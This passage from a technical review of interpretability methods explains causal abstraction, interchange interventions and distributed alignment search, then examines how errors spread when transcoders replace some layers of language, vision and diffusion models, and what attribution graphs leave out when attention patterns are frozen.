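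Each of these tests checks an explanation and an alignment together. If $G$ does not hold $y+w$, the network might still compute $y+w$ somewhere else, so researchers would have to search other groups before rejecting the explanation itself. Similarly, researchers cannot test the claim that Claude 3.5 Haiku computes "Texas" on its way to "Austin" until they specify which activations represent the U.S. state.

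The swap tests whether the network uses the information in its activations, which a probe cannot test. A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a quantity, such as $x+y$, from those activations. It may succeed even if the network never uses that information. If the swap overwrites activations that the network ignores, the output stays at 6.

### Why the new values come from real inputs

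Researchers often interfere with a network in other ways, such as setting neurons to zero, replacing them with their average value, adding random noise or amplifying them far beyond their usual range. Any of these methods can show that a group of neurons matters, but they are less suited to testing what the group represents.

Suppose we fill $G$ with random numbers and the network outputs 31. The $x+y$ explanation makes no prediction about this case, because no value of $A$ corresponds to those numbers. The activations recorded on (4,5,7) correspond to $A=9$ under the explanation. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) justifies using interchange interventions on the grounds that the input and the explanation together determine what each inserted value means.

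Zeroing a group is also a weaker test. Setting $G$ to zero will probably ruin the answer whether $G$ holds $x+y$ or $y+w$. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues likewise argue that ablation, the general name for removing part of a network, can show that a model uses a concept but not how it uses it.

Interchange interventions insert only values that $G$ takes on ordinary inputs, but they can still leave the network as a whole in an unfamiliar state. After the swap, $G$ holds a 9 while earlier layers still hold $x=1$ and $y=2$, a combination that no ordinary input produces. This is unavoidable, because the test is meant to separate variables that normally move together.

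### From exact to approximate abstraction

Trained networks rarely satisfy the commuting condition exactly, so researchers measure how nearly they do. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues define a general score for this:

$$\mathbb{S}_{i \sim P}\Big[\mathrm{Sim}\big(\tau(\mathcal{L}_i),\ \mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}\big)\Big]$$

The function $\mathrm{Sim}$ measures how close the two results are, $P$ is a probability distribution over interventions, and $\mathbb{S}$ is a statistic that summarizes the similarity scores, such as the mean. Here the intervention $i$ also sets the input. An explanation is an approximate abstraction if its score passes a chosen threshold.

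Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the most common version. It takes the mean, and it counts a swap as 1 if the network's output matches the prediction and as 0 otherwise. For a set $D$ of pairs of base $b$ and source $s$,

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D} \mathbf{1}\Big[\mathcal{L}_{G \leftarrow G(s)}(b) = \mathcal{H}_{A \leftarrow A(s)}(b)\Big]$$

where $G(s)$ and $A(s)$ are the values that the neurons and the variable take on the source, and the comparison is between outputs. If the source is always the same as the base, the swap changes nothing and IIA becomes ordinary output accuracy.

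Suppose the network keeps $x+y$ in $G$ and all digits are equally likely. The $x+y$ explanation has an IIA of 100 per cent. The $y+w$ explanation is right only when $x$ and $w$ change by the same amount from base to source, which happens for 6.7 per cent of pairs. Both explanations have an output accuracy of 100 per cent.

Wrong explanations can score higher than this on other tasks. If the network only had to classify the sum as even or odd, a wrong explanation could be right about half the time by chance, so an IIA of 60 per cent would be much weaker evidence than it is for exact sums.

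Mean IIA, like average FVU or KL divergence, can hide failures on rare inputs. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) proposes a stricter measure based on the largest error over all interventions. It also proves that if an approximate abstraction has a constructive state map consistent with both models, the explanation is an exact abstraction of a low-level model similar to the original.

### Distributed alignment search

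Constructive abstraction assumes that each variable has its own neurons. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues built a network by hand that meets this assumption. It takes two pairs of shapes and decides whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or neither does. Four neurons encode whether the first pair matches, and another four encode whether the second does. They checked every interchange intervention by computer, including the 531,441 that replace both variables at once, and none failed. Researchers who trained a network on the same task could not find groups of neurons like these.

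The reason is that trained networks often spread variables over the same neurons. Suppose the addition network has two neurons at some layer and stores $A=x+y$ along the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $w$ along $(-0.8, 0.6)$. On the base (1,2,3), where $A$ and $w$ are both 3, the neurons' values are $(-0.6, 4.2)$. On the source (4,5,7), where $A=9$ and $w=7$, they are $(-0.2, 11.4)$. Swapping only the first neuron gives an output of 5.92, swapping only the second gives 16.08, and swapping both gives 16. None of these swaps gives $9+3=12$, the output expected when only $A$ is replaced, although the network does compute $x+y$.

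The solution is to swap a direction instead of a neuron. Let $h_b$ and $h_s$ be the activations on base and source, and let $R$ be a matrix whose $k$ columns are perpendicular directions of length 1. The new activations are

$$h' = h_b + R R^{\top}(h_s - h_b)$$

which takes the part of the activations along those directions from the source and everything else from the base. With the single direction $(0.6, 0.8)$, the result is $(3, 9)$. That represents $A=9$ and $w=3$, and the output is 12 as predicted.

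In a real network, nobody knows the directions in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns them. Researchers fix the network and the explanation, then adjust $R$ by gradient descent to minimise the difference between the network's output after a swap and the output the explanation predicts:

$$\min_R \sum_{(b,s)} \mathrm{CE}\Big(\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{swap}(R,s)}(b),\ \mathcal{H}_{A \leftarrow A(s)}(b)\Big)$$

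where CE is the cross-entropy, a standard measure of prediction error. The original method needed researchers to try different values of $k$ by hand. A later version in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns the number of dimensions along with the directions.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), which introduced DAS, reports perfect alignments in two experiments. One of them shows why a perfect alignment can be less informative than it looks. In that experiment, on lexical entailment (whether one word's meaning implies another's, as "poodle" implies "dog"), DAS found directions that behaved exactly like a variable for the relation between the words. But those directions could be broken down into parts that encoded the identity of each word. Swapping both words also swaps their relation, so the test could not distinguish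 a network that has already worked out the relation from one that has only stored the words. In the other experiment, an equality task, the representation could not be broken down this way, which is better evidence that the network had computed the relation by that point.

DAS also searches for the alignment most favorable to the explanation. A high IIA on the training pairs may result from overfitting, so researchers need to measure IIA on new inputs.

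### Explanations that fit only some inputs

An explanation with an IIA of 70 per cent could be right about most inputs or misleading about all of them. Geiger and colleagues (2021) looked for the largest set of inputs on which an explanation never failed. Pîslar and colleagues consider this approach too rigid, since a single failed swap counts as total failure, and propose combining several explanations that each cover some of the inputs.

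They trained GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, to add three numbers from 1 to 10 without error. They then used DAS to look for seven possible intermediate variables at each layer: each number alone, each sum of two numbers, and the total. Up to layer 4, the model kept the three numbers separate. By layer 11, only the total remained. In between, the only fully accurate explanation was the one with the total as its intermediate variable, which had an IIA of 100 per cent at every layer. That explanation is trivial, because it means only that the model has the answer somewhere. Among the sums of two numbers, the sum of the first two fitted best, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and has no access to the third number while processing the second.

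A combined causal model divides the inputs into sets and applies a different explanation to each. For example, it might add the first two numbers first when $x$ is at most 3, and the last two first when $x$ is between 4 and 6. Inputs that no explanation fits go to the trivial one. Pîslar and colleagues call the share of inputs that receive a non-trivial explanation the "strength" of the combined model:

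$$\text{strength} = 1 - \frac{|\Delta_{\text{trivial}}|}{|\text{all inputs}|}$$

where $\Delta_{\text{trivial}}$ is the set of inputs left to the trivial explanation. To build the sets, they test swaps between all pairs of inputs. For each explanation they then collect as many inputs as they can while keeping its IIA within the set above a threshold, assign the largest set and repeat with what is left.

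At thresholds of 90 per cent and above, combined models covered more inputs than any of their parts. In a second task, with 64 logical expressions such as "not (true and not false)", single explanations covered at most half of the inputs at an IIA of 100 per cent, while combinations covered 75 per cent in one case and 88 per cent in another. At a threshold of 80 per cent, single explanations already covered every input, so combining them made no difference.

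These results support the idea that a network can be at different stages of a computation on different inputs. But the swaps that determine the sets also determine the score, and the threshold applies only to swaps within a set, so some inputs may be assigned an explanation that succeeded on them by chance. The method also doesn't identify what in the network would make it treat inputs differently. A combined model would be more convincing if the sets followed a simple rule that also held for new inputs.

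### When does a network implement a computation?

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses causal abstraction to address the older philosophical question of what it takes for a physical system to carry out a particular computation. Early accounts required only a mapping from the system's states to the computation's states such that the system's transitions match the computation's. The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that such mappings are so easy to find that saying a system carries out a computation becomes trivial.

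Their own account builds on causal abstraction. A translation redescribes a system with new variables without losing information, as when we describe the activations of two neurons along two different directions. A system implements a computation if the computation is a constructive abstraction of some permitted translation of the system. For the trained network that compares pairs of shapes, a rotation of its activations is a sufficient translation. The definition depends on which translations we permit. If we permitted all of them, nearly every network that solves a task would implement every algorithm for it.

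They illustrate the difficulty with a circuit that solves the shape task using two internal variables. $D_1$ records whether the first pair matches, and $D_2$ computes the final answer directly from all four shapes. Nothing in the circuit computes whether the second pair matches, but we can infer this from $D_1$ and $D_2$, because the second pair matches exactly when they agree. A translation can therefore turn $D_2$ into a variable for the second pair, and under this translation the circuit implements an algorithm that checks each pair separately. But to change the translated variable for the first pair without changing the one for the second, we would have to fix $D_1$ and also replace the function that computes $D_2$.

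Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that this circuit uses the pair-by-pair algorithm in a minimal sense, because the translation correctly predicts the result of every matching intervention. Many people would deny that it really uses the algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard also hold that some true claims of this kind are not good explanations. A good explanation should also predict what the system will do on untested inputs, which is more likely if its variables are ones the system itself relies on. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, are more cautious, treating alignment with an algorithm as necessary but not sufficient for the network to implement it.

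Some evidence suggests that simple translations help with prediction. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite experiments that used only linear translations, in which locating a model's causal variables helped to predict its behaviour on altered versions of a task. In one task, the model judges whether a price lies between two numbers, and the altered versions change details such as the currency. A model that has a general variable for the comparison should handle Turkish lira as well as Canadian dollars, but an alignment that fits only the original prompts gives no reason to expect this.

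## What follows when only some layers are replaced?

A partial replacement model mixes substitutes with original layers, so an explanation based on it can be right about one part of the computation and wrong about another. Whether the model supports a claim depends on the claim and on which layers researchers replaced.

### The hybrid as a chain of blocks

Treat every attention layer and every MLP as one block, and number the blocks in the order in which they run. Let $x_\ell$ be the residual stream, for all tokens together, as it enters block $\ell$, and let $g_\ell$ be the function that the block computes, normalisation included. The original model is then a chain:

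$$x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell + g_\ell(x_\ell)$$

Researchers choose a set $S$ of blocks and train a substitute $\hat g_\ell$ for each of them. The hybrid is the same chain with those functions exchanged:

$$\hat x_{\ell+1} = \hat x_\ell + h_\ell(\hat x_\ell), \qquad h_\ell = \begin{cases}\hat g_\ell & \text{if } \ell \in S\\ g_\ell & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Both chains start from the same embeddings. In the standard replacement model that Barez and colleagues describe, $S$ contains every MLP and no attention layer.

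The original model and the partial replacement have identical states up to the first replaced block. Every later block, replaced or not, receives an altered state. The later original blocks still compute their original functions, but on inputs that the original model might never have produced.

Replacing $g_\ell$ with $\hat g_\ell$ is an intervention, which Geiger and colleagues call "soft" because it gives a variable a new function instead of a fixed value. The hybrid is the original model under this intervention, and the substitutes are good if the intervention does not change what we want to make claims about.

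### What a claim about the original requires

Someone who studies a hybrid might claim that the state at some layer carries certain information, that a replaced layer computes its output in a certain way, or that an effect travels from one layer to another through original layers. Each claim requires a different version of the commuting condition.

Take a state claim, for example that the stream carries "Texas" when it enters block 20. Let $T_{20}(x)$ be the output that the original's remaining blocks compute from the state $x$. For every base $b$ and source $s$, we need

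$$T_{20}\big(\mathrm{swap}(x_{20}(b),\, x_{20}(s))\big) = \mathcal{H}_{A \leftarrow A(s)}(b)$$

where the swap takes only the part of the state aligned with the variable $A$ (here, the U.S. state) from the source. The condition doesn't mention any substitute. A transcoder can suggest which direction to swap, but the evidence comes from the original model. If researchers run the swap in the hybrid instead, the result carries over only if the hybrid's later blocks respond to the swapped state as the original's would.

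A mechanism claim is about what happens between a block's input and its output, for example that an MLP promotes "Austin" by combining a feature for Texas with a feature for capitals. It needs an alignment map that assigns to each feature $z_j$ a group $N_j$ of neurons or directions inside the original MLP. Setting the feature in the substitute must then have the same effect as setting its group in the original:

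$$\hat g_\ell\big(x;\ z_j \leftarrow z_j(x')\big) = g_\ell\big(x;\ N_j \leftarrow N_j(x')\big)$$

for all relevant states $x$ and $x'$.

A substitute can match the block's output on every input and still fail this condition. Geiger and colleagues describe a small network that finds the larger of two positive numbers $a$ and $b$ by computing

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b) + \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a) + \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b)\big]$$

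Suppose we replace it with $\mathrm{ReLU}(a) + \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a)$, which always gives the same output. The unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a)$ has the same activation in both versions. For $a=3$ and $b=5$, its activation is 2 and both versions output 5. If we set the unit to zero, the original outputs 4 and the substitute outputs 3. The substitute therefore misrepresents the unit's effect on the output, even though its reconstruction error is zero everywhere.

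Comparing only a block's inputs and outputs treats the block as a causal model with two variables and nothing in between. Geiger and colleagues make the same point about LIME, a method that explains a model's prediction by fitting a simpler model to its behaviour near one input. LIME gives the same explanation for any two models that behave alike, even if they work differently inside. Judging a transcoder only by its output has the same limitation, though for one block instead of a whole network.

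A path claim might be that a "Dallas" feature at layer 4 activates a "Texas" feature at layer 15, with original layers in between. The usual test is path patching. Researchers set the sender $u$ to its value on a source input, hold a chosen set of other variables $F$ at their base values so that the effect can't take a different route, and record the receiver $r$. The condition is

$$\hat r\big(b;\ u \leftarrow u(s),\ F \leftarrow F(b)\big) = r\big(b;\ u \leftarrow u(s),\ F \leftarrow F(b)\big)$$

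with the hybrid on the left and the original on the right. The original has no transcoder features, so on the right researchers have to write the sender's decoder vector into the stream and read the receiver with its encoder vector.

Original layers along the path are an advantage here because they respond to a given state exactly as the original model does, but nobody has explained what they do with it. *DifFRACT*, for example, studies the image generator FLUX.1[schnell], which starts from noise and runs its whole network four times, removing some of the noise at each step. For an intervention, only the MLP that contains the chosen feature runs as a transcoder, and everything else stays original. Multiplying the activations of a group of text features for "cat" by −30 during the first two steps removed the cat from 72 per cent of 36 images, while the same change during the last two steps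 removed it from none. So the text features affect the picture early and through dozens of original blocks, but the experiment doesn't identify the route through those blocks.

### How errors travel through the chain

All these conditions compare two runs, so it helps to know how far apart the runs can drift. Let $d_\ell = \lVert \hat x_\ell - x_\ell \rVert$ be the distance between the hybrid's state and the original's. Subtracting one chain from the other, and adding and subtracting $h_\ell(x_\ell)$, gives

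$$\hat x_{\ell+1} - x_{\ell+1} = (\hat x_\ell - x_\ell) + \big[h_\ell(\hat x_\ell) - h_\ell(x_\ell)\big] + \big[h_\ell(x_\ell) - g_\ell(x_\ell)\big]$$

The middle term compares the responses of one block to two states. Let $K_\ell$ be the Lipschitz constant of that block, the largest factor by which it can magnify the distance between two inputs. The middle term is then at most $K_\ell d_\ell$ long. The last term is the substitute's reconstruction error on the original's own state. Its length is $e_\ell$, which is zero if the block is still original. Therefore

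$$d_{\ell+1} \le (1 + K_\ell)\, d_\ell + e_\ell$$

This is a derivation from the definitions, but its components are already published. *Neural Network Approximations of Compositional Functions With Applications to Dynamical Systems* (2020) also uses Lipschitz constants to analyse how the errors of substituted parts spread through a network. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) proves the factor $1+K$ for residual layers, and the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) gives the same factor. The derivation is longer for a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), because a CLT's output at one layer also depends on the errors in the states at earlier layers.

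Suppose a chain has three blocks, with $K = 0.5$ for each and a reconstruction error of 0.1 for each replaced block. The largest possible distances are:

| Replaced blocks | After block 1 | After block 2 | After block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| all three | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.475 |
| only the first | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.225 |
| only the second | 0 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| only the last | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

The final errors for the single blocks add up to the final error for all three. This is because the recursion unrolls into a sum with one term per replaced block:

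$$d_{\text{final}} \le \sum_{\ell \in S} e_\ell \prod_{k > \ell} (1 + K_k)$$

Each block's own error is multiplied by the growth factor of every later block, whether that block is original or replaced. The same error can therefore do more than twice as much damage in the first block as in the last.

Later blocks can also shrink an error, but there is a limit when $K$ is below 1. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* proves that such a residual layer preserves at least a fraction $1-K$ of the distance between any two inputs. If only the first block in the example is replaced, its error of 0.1 must still be at least 0.025 at the end.

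The upper bound is a worst case, and for deep networks it is far too loose to use as a guarantee. In a chain of 28 blocks with $K=0.5$, the factor on the first block's error is about 57,000. In *Universal Approximation Constraints of Narrow ResNets* (2026), a bound comparing a residual network with a plain feed-forward one can also grow exponentially with depth unless the layers are sufficiently contractive. Real errors may cancel or lie in directions that have little effect on later layers. The recursion is more useful for deciding which measurements matter.

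One of these is the error under intervention. If researchers swap part of a state in both models, the later blocks receive states that no ordinary input produces, so $e_\ell$ has to be the error on those states. Suppose the substitutes for the last two blocks of the example each have an error of 0.1 on ordinary text but 0.4 after the swap. The bound on the final distance then rises from 0.25 to 1.0. If the swap moves the original model's final state by only 0.8, the error could be larger than the effect researchers want to measure.

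A low error on ordinary text does not rule this out. *Replacement Learning* (2026) removes blocks from a network and builds substitutes from the weights of neighbouring layers. It defines a block's replacement error on the data that reach that block, so a substitute with zero error may still be wrong on other data. In language models, Ameisen and colleagues found that the mismatch after a perturbation grew with depth.

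JumpReLU causes a different problem. Suppose a feature has a threshold of 0.5, and its encoder and decoder vectors both have length 1. The feature writes nothing at a preactivation of 0.49, but writes a vector of length 0.51 at a preactivation of 0.51. A change of 0.02 in the input has therefore changed the output by 0.51, about 25 times as much. This ratio grows without limit as the two inputs approach the threshold from opposite sides, so the substitute has no finite Lipschitz constant there and the bound fails. Transcoders that keep only the $k$ strongest features have the same problem when two features nearly tie for the last place.

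We can repair the bound in two ways. We can add a term for every feature that is active in one run and silent in the other, equal to the feature's threshold times the length of its decoder vector. Or we can use the original block's Lipschitz constant, in which case $e_\ell$ must be the substitute's error on the hybrid's state instead of on the original network's state. The second repair requires running the hybrid, so scores from recorded activations aren't enough.

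### One layer or all of them in a language model

Dunefsky and colleagues reported in 2024 that replacing several MLPs with transcoders at once was possible but degraded the model much more than replacing one. When they replaced all 12 MLPs in GPT-2 small, prediction loss rose from 3.59 to 4.23 nats. With the first and last MLPs left intact, the loss was 4.06, so replacing those two layers accounted for about a quarter of the increase.

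Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, studied the problem more systematically in a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They compared three ways of inserting transcoders:

- In the single-layer test, one transcoder replaces one MLP and the other three MLPs stay original.
- In the error-propagating test, transcoders replace all four MLPs, and each reads the stream as the earlier transcoders have altered it.
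- In the clean-input test, transcoders also replace all four, but each reads the stream that the original model would have had at that point.

They trained separate transcoders for each arrangement, with the KL divergence between the hybrid's predictions and the original's as the loss. Then they tested them in the other arrangements too. For per-layer transcoders (PLTs), the increase in cross-entropy was:

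| Training arrangement | Same arrangement in the test | Different arrangement in the test |
|---|---|---|
| error-propagating | as low as 0.32 | 1.6 to 2.2 (clean-input) |
| clean-input | as low as 0.18 | 2.9 to 3.5 (error-propagating) |
| single-layer | 0.13 to 0.19 | 0.56 to 0.99 (all four inserted) |

The arrangement would hardly matter if each transcoder were an exact copy of its MLP, but Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the error-propagating transcoders had learned to compensate for the mistakes of earlier ones. The hybrid then predicts well because several wrong layers correct each other. The recursion therefore limits the final error when the error in every block is small, but a small final error doesn't imply small errors in the blocks.

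The single-layer transcoders could not have learned this, and they were the most robust of the three. If their separate losses just added up, inserting all four would give a total of about 0.5 to 0.8. The actual range is somewhat higher, which suggests that errors from earlier layers made the later ones worse, though not dramatically in a network this shallow.

These transcoders are unusual because they were trained to match the final prediction instead of each MLP's output. Still, the experiment suggests that any replacement model can be checked with little compute by inserting each substitute alone, then all of them together, and seeing whether the individual and combined results are consistent.

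### Replacing ranges of layers in a vision transformer

The most detailed evidence on which layers to replace comes from image classification. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) trained CLTs on two versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and treats each as a token. It adds a token called CLS, whose final state represents the whole image. CLIP classifies an image by comparing this state with text descriptions of the possible classes and picking the closest.

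Both versions have 12 layers, numbered 0 to 11. Chatzoudis and colleagues trained the CLTs on activations from the unmodified model, then replaced the MLPs in ranges of layers that all ended at layer 11. Errors from each replaced layer carried into the later ones. The CLTs reconstructed the MLP outputs well by the usual standards. Averaged over layers, they explained 85 to 95 per cent of the variance, depending on the dataset, model and sparsity method.

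With the coarser of the two models, ViT-B/32, and CLTs that keep the 128 strongest features per token, classification accuracy in per cent was:

| Replaced layers | CIFAR-100 | COCO | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 61.65 | 43.12 | 80.42 |
| 10 to 11 | 61.20 | 43.10 | 80.58 |
| 7 to 11 | 62.08 | 43.10 | 80.44 |
| 3 to 11 | 54.84 | 41.34 | 75.36 |
| 0 to 11 | 51.12 | 39.12 | 68.90 |

Replacing the last five MLPs caused no measurable drop in performance, while replacing all 12 lowered it by between 4 and 11.5 percentage points. PLTs showed the same pattern and did slightly better than CLTs when they replaced every layer.

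On CIFAR-100, these CLTs explained at least 96 per cent of the variance at layers 0 and 11 but only about 86 per cent around layers 7 to 9. Replacing layers 7 to 11 was still safe, although that range includes the layers with the worst reconstruction. Accuracy fell only when the range also included earlier layers, which we would not have expected from the individual reconstruction scores. The recursion predicts this pattern if an error's position matters more than its size.

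The architecture probably explains part of the result too. CLIP classifies from the CLS token, and information moves between tokens only through attention. No attention layer follows the MLP in layer 11, so whatever that MLP writes to the patch tokens can't affect the answer. An error in a patch token at layer 3 can reach CLS through any of the eight later attention layers. When Chatzoudis and colleagues replaced the MLPs for the CLS token alone, accuracy stayed at its original level even with all 12 layers replaced. But the original MLPs still processed the other 49 tokens.

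Accuracy is also a loose measure of how closely a hybrid agrees with the original. Some hybrids are more accurate than the original, so they must give different answers on some images. On CIFAR-100, for example, one type of CLT raised accuracy to 62.85 per cent when it replaced layers 7 to 11. Even two models with equal accuracy can disagree on many images.

When layers 7 to 11 are replaced, the state entering layer 7 is identical to the original model's, so any finding about what that state contains holds for the original. The accuracy figures also support the claim that sparse features can do the job of the late MLPs on this task, but not a claim about how the original MLPs do it.

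Chatzoudis and colleagues do attempt such a claim. They split the CLT's output at the last layer into contributions from each earlier layer, ranked the contributions, and removed the largest. On ImageNet-100, accuracy fell from 80.5 to 74.9 per cent. When they kept only the top four of the 12 contributions, accuracy was 80.6 per cent. They conclude that a few source layers dominate the original model's final representation.

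This claim seems too strong. In the original model, the last MLP's only input is the stream as it enters that MLP. It has no separate connection to layer 2 or layer 5. Those connections exist only in the CLT, so removing one tests what the CLT depends on. To make the same claim about the original model, researchers would have to remove the corresponding information from its stream and get a similar drop.

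### Replacing 32 MLPs in an image generator

Errors can propagate much further in a diffusion model, because each denoising step starts from the result of the last. In *DifFRACT*, transcoders replaced 32 MLPs in FLUX at once, without stored error terms. These were the image and text MLPs in the first 16 of the model's 57 blocks, so more than two thirds of the blocks were unchanged.

Each transcoder looked reasonable on its own, with a normalised error between 0.04 and 0.30 for the image MLPs and at most 0.011 for the text MLPs. The researchers then compared the hybrid's final output with the original's on 512 prompts, before the step that turns it into pixels. The cosine similarity averaged 0.78, where 1 would mean that the two outputs pointed in the same direction. The hybrid's pictures kept the overall composition, object placement and style, but differed in textures, small objects and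 sharp edges.

The researchers consider this faithful enough for circuit analysis, but that depends on the circuit. A claim about why there is a cat in the picture may still hold, but a claim about the texture of its fur concerns a detail that the hybrid gets wrong. A similarity of 0.78 is also hard to judge without a reference point, such as the similarity between two pictures that FLUX makes from the same prompt with different starting noise.

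A second experiment in the same study isolates the effect of which step uses the replacement. The researchers added the stored error terms back, which left only tiny rounding errors, and used the resulting model for one of the four denoising steps. The original model ran the other three. The mean squared difference in the final output was 0.00008 when the replacement ran the last step and 0.025, about 300 times as large, when it ran the first. Leaving later steps unreplaced therefore doesn't ensure that they will correct an early error, and here they greatly amplified it.

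Late layers aren't always easier to replace. Their errors pass through fewer blocks, but that helps little if the errors are very large. *Learnable Pulse Accumulation for On-Device Speech Recognition* (2026) replaced the attention mechanism in layers of a 12-layer speech recogniser with one that needs less computation, for speed rather than interpretability. The squared error of the substitute for the last layer was about 60 times that for the first. Results worsened sharply after eight or nine replacements, and going from nine to ten added 13 to 20 percentage points to the word error rate. Replacing the layers with the lowest errors first gave better results at every stage.

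### Is it safer to replace fewer layers?

The bound seems to support replacing as few layers as possible, since each block that keeps its original form adds no error of its own.

Restoring an original block can still increase the actual error. Suppose one substitute writes 0.1 too much in some direction, and a later one, trained together with it, writes 0.1 too little. The hybrid with both substitutes is exact because their errors cancel, but restoring either original block leaves an error of 0.1. The transcoders that Bushnaq and colleagues trained in the error-propagating arrangement depend on each other in this way.

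A bigger problem is that a hybrid with fewer replaced layers explains less. With no layers replaced, it matches the original model perfectly but explains nothing. In the vision transformer, replacing layers 10 and 11 barely worsens the match, but it exposes the features of only two of the 12 MLPs. If the model has already recognised a dog by layer 9, the features in layer 10 may just pass the result along. A correct account of those features could therefore miss how the model recognised the dog.

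Choosing which layers to replace by their scores makes this problem worse. Replacing a layer may leave accuracy unchanged because the substitute is good, or because the layer hardly matters for the task. To find out which, researchers can delete the same MLPs or replace their outputs with an average. If accuracy still stays the same, the transcoders' success in those layers is little evidence that they are good substitutes.

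The best choice of layers therefore depends on the claim. For a claim about what information a state carries, researchers don't need substitutes, because they can swap the relevant direction in the original model. For a claim about how one MLP works, it makes sense to replace only that MLP, so that errors from other substitutes don't reach its replacement, and to test the replacement on intervened states as well as ordinary ones. A claim that names the steps along a path needs a substitute at each step, and such paths usually still have gaps at the attention layers.

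For a long path, researchers can check whether the result depends on any particular substitute by running the intervention with every layer on the path replaced, then repeating it with one original layer restored at a time. If the effect on the receiver disappears when layer 9 is restored, the substitute at layer 9 was producing it. A path through 28 layers takes only 29 runs. The check can miss errors that two substitutes share, since restoring one leaves the other in place.

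## What do unreplaced attention layers and error terms leave unexplained?

The attention patterns and error terms in a standard attribution graph are constants recorded on one prompt, so the graph can't show what caused them. It also normally omits features whose inactivity affects the answer.

### Where a head looks and what it moves

An attention head has two jobs: choosing which tokens to draw on, and moving information from them. For one head, let $x_i$ be the normalised residual stream at token $i$. Then

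$$s_{ij} = x_i^\top W_{QK}\,x_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\,W_{OV}\,x_j$$

The query-key matrix $W_{QK}$ scores how well token $j$ (the key) matches token $i$ (the query). The softmax function turns these scores into weights that add up to 1, which form the attention pattern. The output-value matrix $W_{OV}$ determines what the head copies from each token into its output $o_i$.

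A small change in the stream can affect the output through either job:

$$\Delta o_i \approx \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,W_{OV}\,\Delta x_j + \sum_j \Delta\alpha_{ij}\,W_{OV}\,x_j$$

The local replacement model keeps the attention weights $\alpha$ fixed at their stored values, so the second sum is always zero. An attribution graph therefore shows what information a head moved (OV) but not why the head attended to those positions (QK).

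The graph omits effects that pass through the attention pattern, and these can be large. Suppose a head gives two tokens scores of 2 and 0, which produce attention weights of 0.88 and 0.12. Before weighting, the first token contributes 1.0 towards the right answer and the second contributes nothing, so the head's output is 0.88. If we remove a feature that was responsible for the whole score of 2 but that the head doesn't copy, the weights become equal and the output falls to 0.50. The graph predicts no change because this feature affected only the pattern.

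### Two prompts where attention does the work

Ameisen and colleagues describe two prompts on which this limitation hides the most interesting step. In one, Claude 3.5 Haiku is given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" and continues with "Sally". The graph has direct edges from features for "Sally" on the earlier token to features that promote "Sally" as the next word. These edges show only that Haiku produced "Sally" because "Sally" was in the text. They don't explain why Haiku copied that word rather than another one in the prompt, such as "visiting".

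Earlier research on small models suggests that the model uses induction heads, which look for a previous occurrence of the current token and attend to the token that followed it. Here the current token is "Aunt", so these heads would attend to "Sally", which followed the first "Aunt". Ameisen and colleagues admit that their method might be a regression here, since older methods could find this mechanism.

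The other prompt asks in what year World War II ended and offers (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku answers "B". In the graph, a feature that fires on text following "(b)" promotes this answer, but the graph doesn't show how Haiku recognised 1945 as correct. It could look much the same for a model that picked (B) because the middle option is often right.

Ameisen and colleagues searched manually and found three features that seem to fire on the correct option of a multiple-choice question. Interventions showed that these features were crucial. They suspected that the final token attends to whichever option carries these features, but they could not check this with the graph.

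### Claims that hold for a given attention pattern

The most that such a graph can support is a conditional claim: "given this attention pattern, these features produced the output". Let $T(I)$ be the original model's output after an intervention $I$ on some features, and let $T(I \mid \alpha)$ be its output when we also hold every attention pattern at its undisturbed value. If $G(I)$ is the output that the graph predicts, the conditional claim requires

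$$G(I) = T(I \mid \alpha)$$

A claim that is conditional on fixed attention patterns does not require $G(I) = T(I)$, where $T(I)$ is what happens when the model's attention is free to respond. Ameisen and colleagues also hold the patterns fixed when they intervene in the original model. A successful test of this kind supports the conditional claim, but gives little evidence about what the features would do if attention could respond.

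Freezing attention can reverse the result of an experiment. In one case that Lindsey and colleagues studied, suppressing features for the start of a new sentence made Haiku refuse a harmful request outright when attention was frozen, but Haiku kept complying when attention was free to change.

A conditional claim is often enough when the step of interest happens inside the MLPs. Ameisen and colleagues say they concentrated on such cases and found many others in which frozen attention made the graphs "essentially useless", so their published examples are a poor guide to how often a graph will explain a new prompt. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that they gained satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

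Researchers still use frozen attention patterns for questions in which attention is probably central. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) examines models that answer from retrieved documents. It replaces the MLPs with transcoders, freezes the attention patterns and adds up the attributions between each pair of tokens. An edge from a passage to the answer can show that the model used the passage, but if that was the wrong passage, the graph can't show why the model attended to it.

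### Error terms as constants

Error nodes have no incoming edges, so the explanation stops wherever they supply a large part of a feature's input. For example, error nodes cover nearly all of the disguised text in one garbled harmful request.

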